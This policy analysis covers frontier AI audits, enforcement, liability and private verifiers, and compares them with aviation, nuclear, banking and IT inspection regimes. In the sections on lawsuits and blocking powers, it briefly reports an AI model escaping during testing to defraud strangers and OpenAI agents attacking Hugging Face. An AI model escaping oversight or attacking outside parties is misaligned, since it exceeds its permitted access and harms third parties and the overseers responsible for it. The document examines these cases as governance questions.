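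By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The order of these steps is odd because each company writes the standards it will be audited against, and it does not need to have them until a month after the auditor arrives. This could work if the auditors spent January criticising drafts, but the commitments do not include this. They also contain no deadline for finishing an audit and no duty to publish one.

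The published commitments do not name the auditors or set qualifications for them. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, and could perhaps present one of them as its auditor. Other companies had about four weeks to find an auditor in a field with very few qualified firms. A large accounting firm could be available at short notice and would know how to examine internal controls, but it would probably need outside help to judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

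Since the pledges are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment and the government's displeasure. That displeasure could be serious, given what happened to Anthropic's models in June. California's SB 53 also provides an indirect check. It forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have an independent auditor might be breaking the law if the auditor had no real access.

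The accord will not exempt anyone from an audit in Illinois. The state will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if the federal document requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The accord is a voluntary promise to hire an auditor, which falls well short of that requirement.

The accord may be most useful as practice for the Illinois duty. If the six companies do hire auditors, some of them will have a year's experience by the time that duty begins, and legislators could learn which kinds of access caused problems. They will learn much less if the contracts and findings stay private.

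### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which a regulator can enforce, puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did that month, but they must still comply with the Act and show how they do so.

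A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to report each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must assess four dangers in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people.

The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip this if the model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one that it has already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip this if it has searched for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

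The exception for failed searches is understandable, since a rule that nobody can satisfy would work as a ban. But it weakens the duty when auditors are scarce, and a company could make a failed search more likely by offering low pay or poor access. The AI Office should examine the terms a company offered before accepting that no suitable auditor wanted the job.

These outsiders in Europe test the model for dangerous abilities, which the Illinois auditors do not have to do. The Illinois auditors instead check whether the company has followed its framework, a check the European rules do not require of outsiders. A developer that operates in both places may end up with something close to a full audit, though no single assessor would see all of it.

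The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. The Commission can tell a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of revenue, far more than in any American state. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

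On paper, the EU has the most complete system in the table. It still lacks an agreed standard for what counts as too dangerous, because the harmonised standards that European committees are writing cover other kinds of AI. The AI Office also has to compete with the companies and their auditors for the same small group of specialists.

### Too weak, or too kind to the leaders?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the idea behind SB 53. It proposes that governments avoid regulating too early or too late by trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies would then verify the companies' claims. The disclosures should also inform later laws, as Amodei hoped.

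California's SB 53 lets officials receive reports, hear from whistleblowers and sue over false statements, but it does not provide for regular inspections or require anyone to test a company's claims. Whistleblowers partly fill this gap, since they may know what a framework leaves out, but a system that relies on employees to risk their careers will miss problems that nobody notices or wants to report. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "first step" and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law's narrow definition of an incident supports the second recommendation.

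The contributors' later jobs also show how small this field is. Since finishing work on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the analysis, but they show why rules on job changes will matter for both auditors and officials.

Critics who say the laws lack force have good evidence. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53, and New York's two texts show in detail a similar weakening. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a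 fair defence of the laws as a first step but a less convincing reason to stop there, because disclosures are useful to legislators only if they can tell whether the disclosures are accurate.

Other critics fear that safety rules protect the leading companies from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The state laws offer some support for this suspicion. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little new from them, while a newcomer would have to create a framework from scratch.

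The thresholds address much of the objection. A developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the framework and audit duties, and for larger companies an audit would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The exemption may be too broad, since a well-funded start-up with no product to sell could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover such start-ups without burdening small firms.

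The federal government's unwritten rules are a greater danger to competition, because companies cannot prepare for a secret test and officials could treat friends more gently than rivals. Anthropic was the company that lost its models in June, so the rules did not simply favour the leaders, but a smaller developer might not have survived a similar order.

Newcomers may also struggle to find an auditor. From 2028, Illinois will give a company 90 days to retain one after it becomes a large frontier developer. By then, its established competitors may have long-standing contracts with most of the qualified firms, and a developer may not want an auditor that already sees a competitor's secrets.

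## What makes developers comply: penalties, liability, insurance and licensed private regulators

A developer that breaks California's or Illinois's frontier AI law for the first time risks a fine of up to $1 million. Whether the fine deters it depends on what it would gain by breaking the law and how likely it is to get caught.

A company that cares only about money complies when *p* × *F* ≥ *G*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and penalized for a violation, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is the gain from the violation.

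Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10%, or $5 billion a year. By skipping a month of required tests, it could release the model a month early and gain about $417 million. If its chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty has to reach about $833 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable. A $1 million fine would take back less than 0.3% of the gain even if detection were certain, so better auditing could not make that fine a deterrent.

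The table applies the same calculation to larger penalties. One is from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that has not become law. It would fine developers up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation.

| Consequence | Cost to this developer | Expected cost at a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| State fine for a first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
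| FRONTIER Act fine for 30 days | $30 million | $15 million |
| Largest EU fine, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
| Three months without the new model | $1.25 billion | $625 million |

Only the last two cost the developer more than it gains. Blocking a model also has an advantage over a fixed fine, because the developer loses more when the model is worth more. For every month gained by cheating, the regulator has to keep the model off the market for 1/*p* months (two in this example), and it doesn't need to know what the model earns. But a withdrawal hurts customers who rely on the model, and if officials hesitate for that reason, *p* falls. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, suggests fines that scale with a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

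The calculation omits several factors. Customers may leave after a scandal, victims may sue, and many executives do not want to cause a disaster, whatever the profit. But a month's lead might also win customers who never switch back, which would make the gain much larger than $417 million.

Staff who speak out can also raise the chance of detection. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* notes that bounties for whistleblowers have worked in finance and could work for AI. If the bounty is a share of the fine, the size of the fine matters here too. A tenth of a $1 million fine would not tempt many well-paid engineers to risk their careers, but a tenth of an $833 million fine might.

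Brundage thinks frontier AI needs detailed standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do so. His preferred incentive is a federal law that fines violators and rewards honest reporting of mistakes. He also wants insurers, customers and investors to press for similar standards, since a company that ignores one pressure may respond to another.

### Lawsuits

American tort law already provides some of this pressure. It generally lets people sue a company whose carelessness has injured them or damaged their property. They can sue even over harms that legislators did not foresee, and damages rise with the size of the harm. The threat of a lawsuit also lasts as long as people use the product, whereas a company may relax once it has passed an audit.

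*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that lawsuits are a bad way to deal with harm caused by customers who misuse a model. Victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money. If someone did harm with Manus, a Chinese AI agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model, Anthropic would be the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. Ball also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded, with the rest going to lawyers and administrative costs.

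Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used a phone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who make them, whereas a telephone company can do little about what its customers say. Ball himself lists resistance to "jailbreaks" and monitoring for illicit use among the jobs for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

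He would keep developers liable for what their models do while the developers themselves are using them. His example is an OpenAI model that escapes during a test and starts defrauding strangers, which is similar to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face the following year.

Lawsuits are least effective against the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. When the harm is smaller, it can be hard to prove what caused it. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, let alone show that the attack would have failed without it.

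### Insurers, customers and investors

Insurance could make developers pay for risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that expects to cover the damage has reason to inspect a developer, insist on safeguards and charge more if it finds weaknesses. But a company may take less care once someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers reduce harm below what liability alone would achieve only if they have the potential to do so and conditions let them control moral hazard.

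Those conditions look hard to meet for frontier AI. The insurers who backed Underwriters Laboratories could learn from many past fires, but AI insurers have few past losses to base premiums on, and one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. They may exclude the worst risks, which would remove the incentive where it matters most. Brundage includes insurance among his incentives but doubts that the closest precedent, cyber insurance, is "a great success story".

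Insurance also depends on liability law. If the law protects developers from lawsuits, their insurers have little to lose and little reason to inspect them. Insurers may also stop offering coverage if liability is too unpredictable. Ball recalls that in the 1980s American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford or even find insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award.

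Large customers can require audits without waiting for a court. A defence ministry could refuse to buy from any developer that had not passed one, and a bank could put the same condition in its contracts. These rules are quick to adopt but also quick to waive, and the department that most wants a powerful model will be the most tempted to make an exception. They also give customers no influence over a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

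Frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital, so a lender could ask for an audit before making a large loan. But investors, like developers, profit from an early release, and they can lose only what they put in. They will probably care about a safety failure that would ruin the company, but much less about how much damage it would do to others.

Brundage also suggests attaching safety requirements to imports of restricted goods such as advanced chips. This would use a containment tool to enforce a standard, and developers would find such requirements much harder to ignore than a poor score from a customer.

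### Private regulators that compete for clients

These incentives require someone to decide what counts as safe enough. Governments often lack the expertise, and companies have an interest in a low standard. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, proposes giving the job to private regulators. They argue that methods for predicting and constraining AI behaviour largely do not exist yet, so regulation needs research and development. They expect competition between the regulators to encourage that work.

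*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a system in which a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators, and checks that they achieve those outcomes. Every company covered by the rules must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators work out the detailed rules and may build technology to enforce them.

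Ball's version is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, each publishing its own standards and auditing its clients once a year. The bodies could specialise, for instance in open-weight models. A developer that joined and met the standards could not be sued in tort when other people misused its model, but it would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

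The obvious objection to licensed private regulators is that companies would choose the most lenient one, creating a race to the bottom. These regulators would have even more power than the auditors in Gujarat, because they would write the standards as well as check compliance.

Ball's safeguard against lenient regulators is collective punishment. If a regulator ignores violations and one of its clients causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and every client loses its protection from lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. The safeguard might work in a market with twenty regulators, but if there were only two or three, revoking a licence could remove protection from half the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong, and the commission might be unwilling to do it. Revocation may also come only after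 the harm has happened.

A second approach changes what regulators earn. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market of companies and private regulators. It warns that regulators paid only for the violations they catch have little reason to keep improving their methods when companies appear to behave. It instead recommends "vigilant" incentives, under which regulators normally receive a reward but lose it if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

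The FRONTIER Act contains a similar idea. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would report on them at least every six months. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to carry too much risk, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a business reason to report faults. The bill would also let officials rule on whether a company had redacted too much of a report, a power that METR's arrangement with Anthropic does not include.

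Two other parts of the bill are less reassuring. It would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little more than its licence. It would also treat a model's catastrophic risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them. A developer could then justify a great deal of danger by promising to cure several diseases, and private verifiers rather than elected governments would have to weigh those cures against possible deaths.

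Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. This addresses the race to the bottom most directly, because evaluators could not attract clients by being lenient. It also removes most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark relied on, though evaluators would still compete for good ratings.

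Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that political support for these bodies is growing faster than the work of designing them. They also want verifiers to examine AI systems where people use them, in ordinary companies as well as at frontier developers. That would catch problems that tests of a model alone would miss, but it would leave a small group of experts with less time for each system.

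### What happened to California's SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the licensed private regulators.

In the early version, a company could defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that a private regulator had certified the AI involved. The defence failed only if the company had acted intentionally. This defence was much broader than Ball's proposal, which would not protect reckless companies and would cover only misuse by others.

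The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that April, shows how the bill could have protected companies that ignored known dangers. Suppose a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The analysis adds that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might help to prove intent. The bill also provided little supervision of the private regulators. The attorney general had to approve at least one and could not change its plans, and the regulators would audit their own independence.

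Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms and the exclusion of industry, while the Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the legal shield. McNerney gave ground in stages:

1. In April 2025 he agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence.
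2. A later version dropped the presumption too. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it disappeared when the private regulators became "independent verification organisations", overseen by a new state commission.
3. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).
4. Further amendments removed the commission and gave its work to an existing state agency.

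Governor Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until the start of 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The Consumer Attorneys had argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh such evidence, so the opponents largely won on this point.

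SB 813 originally offered developers too generous a reward, and its final version offers almost none. It may still be useful if others supply the incentive. For example, insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that use a designated verifier, or customers could insist on one. Illinois could also accept California's designation as proof of an auditor's competence.

### The power to block a model

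Fines would have to be very large to deter a frontier developer, so compliance depends heavily on whether anyone can block a release. Developers disagree about granting that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal does not let the evaluator block deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block it.

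A private evaluator is probably the wrong party to hold a veto. It could ruin a company without answering to voters, and developers would have even more reason to seek a friendly evaluator. An evaluator is better placed to give evidence to a public authority that must defend its decision in court.

Anthropic offers legislators several ways to limit that authority. Under one option, the agency could act only if the developer had failed to publish a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Under another option, the agency would have to persuade a court before it could fine a developer or restrict a model, with temporary measures for emergencies.

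These limits would make it hard for officials to punish a company they disliked. The first would also stop them from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. For instance, if an intelligence agency discovered that terrorists were using a model to design a pathogen, the regulator might have to wait for a new evaluation. An exception for evidence from other government bodies, with rapid review by a judge, would reduce this risk.

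*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a licence for every frontier model, issued by a government body on the basis of independent audits. If the government did not respond to an audit within a set time, the model would count as approved, as in American merger reviews. That would stop officials from blocking a product by not responding. It would also let a dangerous model through if the agency was too short of staff to respond in time, and a developer could use up the time by answering questions slowly. The time limit should therefore start only when the auditor confirms that it has the access it needs.

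The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk":

1. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, although the Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
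3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
4. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

An order can cover training and internal use, so it could stop a model like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Disobeying an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. Even that might not be enough by itself, because the developer in the earlier example would earn about $13.7 million a day from its new model. The bill also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for people who wilfully break an order, and executives are likely to take prison more seriously than a fine.

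The protection against political misuse has a gap. Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary issued a final one. A Secretary could halt a company's model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it in court. The halt would cost the example developer about $616 million. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and could not repeat the halt without materially different facts, but a single halt just before a competitor's release could do lasting damage. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or two would close most of the gap.

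The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Officials who wanted to avoid the procedure could still give another reason for a restriction, such as keeping a model away from foreign customers. Beier and MacCarthy, who call the June action a "kill switch", want Congress to hold export controls on AI to the same standards as the rest of the law, because an administration could otherwise use them to bypass the law.

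## How other fields coordinate standards and inspections across borders

A national regulator can keep a foreign product off its own market but usually has no right to inspect the factory that made it. Countries that want such checks have two main options. They can let an international body or officials from other countries inspect them, or they can agree to mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the others' audits or certificates as equal to its own. Five fields have tried one or both of these options for decades.

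| Field | Who sets the standard | Who inspects whom | What failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | ICAO audits governments, and so does the US if their airlines fly there | Publicity; limits on flights to the US |
| Nuclear material | A treaty, and each country's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites | Referral to the UN Security Council |
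| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Officials from other countries assess governments | A place on a public list that banks and investors watch |
| Banking | Basel Committee | Officials from other members review national rules | A bad published grade |
| IT security | Members of the Common Criteria agreement | Licensed laboratories test products, and members check each other's certifiers | No certificate, and so no sale to some government buyers |

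### Civil aviation

ICAO, a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards for areas including pilot training, aircraft maintenance and airports. Each government writes these standards into national law and supervises its own airlines, and ICAO audits the governments. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 member states, according to ICAO (2025).

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how auditors score a country's aviation safety oversight. They work through a fixed list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, and mark an answer unsatisfactory if the country can't show enough evidence. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

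Among 159 countries that ICAO followed from 2014 to 2024, the average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7%. Countries did best at passing aviation laws (78%) and worst at resolving the safety problems they had found (57%), a score that had risen by only two points over the decade.

When ICAO audited countries again, 50 had improved and 39 had got worse, which it sees as a benefit of the audits. This is weak evidence, because a split this close could easily arise by chance, and the countries are not a random sample, since ICAO considers earlier results when it decides whom to visit. In the latest three years, 25 scores rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17, so the average change was slightly negative. ICAO also points out that fatal accidents have declined since the audits began in 1999, even though traffic has grown. It acknowledges that better technology and other safety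 measures helped, and its comparison can't show how much of the decline came from the audits.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, and it does not audit countries often. It carried out 36 full safety audits in three years, and at that pace it would need about 16 years to reach every member. Governments asked to postpone about 30% of its separate security audits in the same period. At the end of 2024, significant safety concerns remained unresolved in six countries, including Russia and Ecuador. ICAO names these countries, but it posts the most serious security concerns only on a protected website.

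The United States adds a penalty that ICAO lacks. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) explains that the agency checks whether a foreign government meets ICAO standards if that country's airlines want to fly to the US or carry passengers under a US airline's flight code. A government that fails receives written findings and has at least 15 days before a final discussion. If it has not corrected the problems by then, the FAA places it in "Category 2", and its airlines face restrictions.

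When the FAA began its assessments in the early 1990s, it found two-thirds of the authorities it assessed deficient. In the Federal Register (2022), the agency wrote that 90% of rated countries now met the standard, and called this broad evidence that the programme works. The programme may well work, but the two figures cover different groups of countries, because the FAA drops countries that have had no flights to the US or similar ties for several years.

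Mexico's experience shows the pressure more clearly. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating, it let Mexican airlines keep their existing flights but barred new routes, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexico regained its rating 28 months later, after American experts visited several times to help its regulator, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Meanwhile, Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries had fallen from 32% to about 27%, according to Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). A critic quoted by Courthouse News claimed a much larger fall, from about 35% to between 16% and 18%, and accused the US of economic motives. Neither figure isolates the effect of the downgrade, since travel was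 also recovering from the pandemic. But accusations of economic motives are hard to avoid when a country rates foreign regulators whose airlines compete with its own.

Aviation authorities use mutual recognition too. Under bilateral agreements, the FAA accepts some foreign approvals of aircraft and parts, and foreign regulators accept some of the FAA's. This spares manufacturers a second full certification, but it can also spread one regulator's mistake to many countries. After the 737 MAX crashes, European officials examined the aircraft themselves. In 2022 the FAA said it would stop accepting a country's approvals as soon as it had serious doubts about that country's oversight, but in 2024 it suspended the policy to reconsider it. Acting on suspicion protects passengers sooner, but it penalises a country before anyone has established that it did something wrong.

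### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons. Nearly all other countries have promised not to build such weapons and to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of records and inspections. The treaty combines steering with containment, since these countries may run reactors if they accept inspections but may not build a bomb whatever the inspections find. Supplier countries add to the containment by restricting exports of sensitive equipment.

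To apply nuclear safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take each site's opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there now. They check the site's records against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

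Inspectors also have numerical targets. They aim to detect, within a set time, the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center reproduces estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon needs between 3 and 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. Measurement error is also a problem at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors have to compensate with seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

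Iraq exposed a more basic weakness in inspections, which had concentrated for two decades on the material that countries declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared one, and that its declared accounts had given little hint of it. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors in Iraq exceptional powers as part of the ceasefire, which few countries would accept unless they had just lost a war. In a history recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, one participant calls these "dream conditions for verification".

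For other countries, the IAEA's members confirmed that inspectors already had the right to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 they also approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear industry and access to more places, often at short notice. The host country may cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

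By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The agency is cautious about what the Protocol's extra access proves, so a country can cooperate fully and still wait years for the IAEA to conclude that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2025, the agency reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had the necessary agreements, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

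Iran's case shows how much depends on what happens after inspectors find a problem. Iran hid enrichment and plutonium work from the IAEA for about twenty years (VERTIC, 2015). The concealment came to light in 2003, and years of inspections, sanctions and negotiations followed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. On the day the bombing began, inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

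The IAEA's powers are limited in such a case. It wrote to Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted, and Iran wrote back that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). The agency's board can refer a country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. In November 2026 the US and three European governments were still pressing Iran at the board to stop "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged much of Iran's enrichment capacity, but inspectors also lost much of their knowledge of what was left.

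The treaty's overall record looks good. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and it went on to build nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 quantitative studies with varying results. Countries that never wanted a bomb had the least to lose by signing, so comparing members with non-members may overstate the treaty's effect.

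Researchers also tend to judge the treaty by how many countries obtain weapons, as *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out, but that number is a poor measure of how well the inspectors do their work. A paper from NTI, an American nonprofit, treats detection and the international response to it as separate requirements, but inspectors can meet only the first.

### Money laundering

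The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to implementing them through the FATF and its regional partners.

Officials from other countries carry out assessments for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). They study the assessed country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and grade both the rules and how well they work in practice. A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF may put it on the "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. The FATF also keeps a blacklist, which includes Iran and North Korea, and calls on other countries to take protective measures against those listed.

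The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors react to it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimates that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) looks at the number of cross-border payments instead and finds a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and statistical controls may not fully account for them.

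The threat of blacklisting appears to change laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did. It is harder to show that the threat reduces crime. The FATF's own 2022 review put compliance with the recommendations at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. Yet only about half of countries had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, and 9% were preventing the misuse of companies effectively. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of criminal proceeds.

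Listing also hurts people who have done nothing wrong, because a bank can reduce its risk by closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms in a listed country, whether or not they launder money.

### Banking

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its best-known standard sets how much of their own capital banks must have to absorb losses. A bank's common equity, which is mainly money from shareholders and retained profits, must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, with further buffers on top. Safe government bonds add little or nothing to risk-weighted assets, while an ordinary company loan may count in full. A bank with $10 billion of loans that count in full would need at least $450 million of common equity for them.

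The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members first agreed on a capital standard in 1988, a year after American and British regulators had announced a joint one. Banks from other countries might have had to meet the American and British standard to do business in New York and London, which gave their governments a good reason to negotiate.

Since 2012, teams from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the Basel text and published a grade. In 2014 they judged the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because it let banks hold less capital against certain loans and derivatives. The EU faced no penalty and kept several of the exceptions. Publicity alone puts limited pressure on a member that is too large for the others to exclude.

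A country's rules can also pass review even though its banks apply them very differently. In 2013 the Committee compared how 32 large banks rated the risk of the same borrowers. At the extremes, the differences could move a 10% capital ratio to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. Later reforms limited how far banks could rely on their own estimates.

According to the Committee's monitoring, the average common-equity ratio of large international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% in the early 2020s, although national regulators would probably have demanded more capital after the financial crisis anyway. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that a bank will survive. Credit Suisse was well above its minimum when customers lost confidence in it and the Swiss authorities arranged its rescue in March 2023.

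### IT security

The Common Criteria agreement relies most heavily on mutual recognition. Before it, a company selling a firewall to several governments might have needed a separate security evaluation for each. Under the agreement, first signed in 1998, a licensed laboratory evaluates the product once, a national certification body reviews the evaluation, and about 30 governments accept the certificate.

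The Common Criteria define seven assurance levels. At level 2, evaluators mostly test the product and study its basic design. At level 4 they also examine detailed design documents and source code, and at level 7 they expect mathematical proofs about the design. Governments originally recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, with an exception for products evaluated against a jointly written profile that specifies the tests for that type of product. A country can still issue a level 5 certificate, but most other members don't have to accept the part of the evaluation above level 2.

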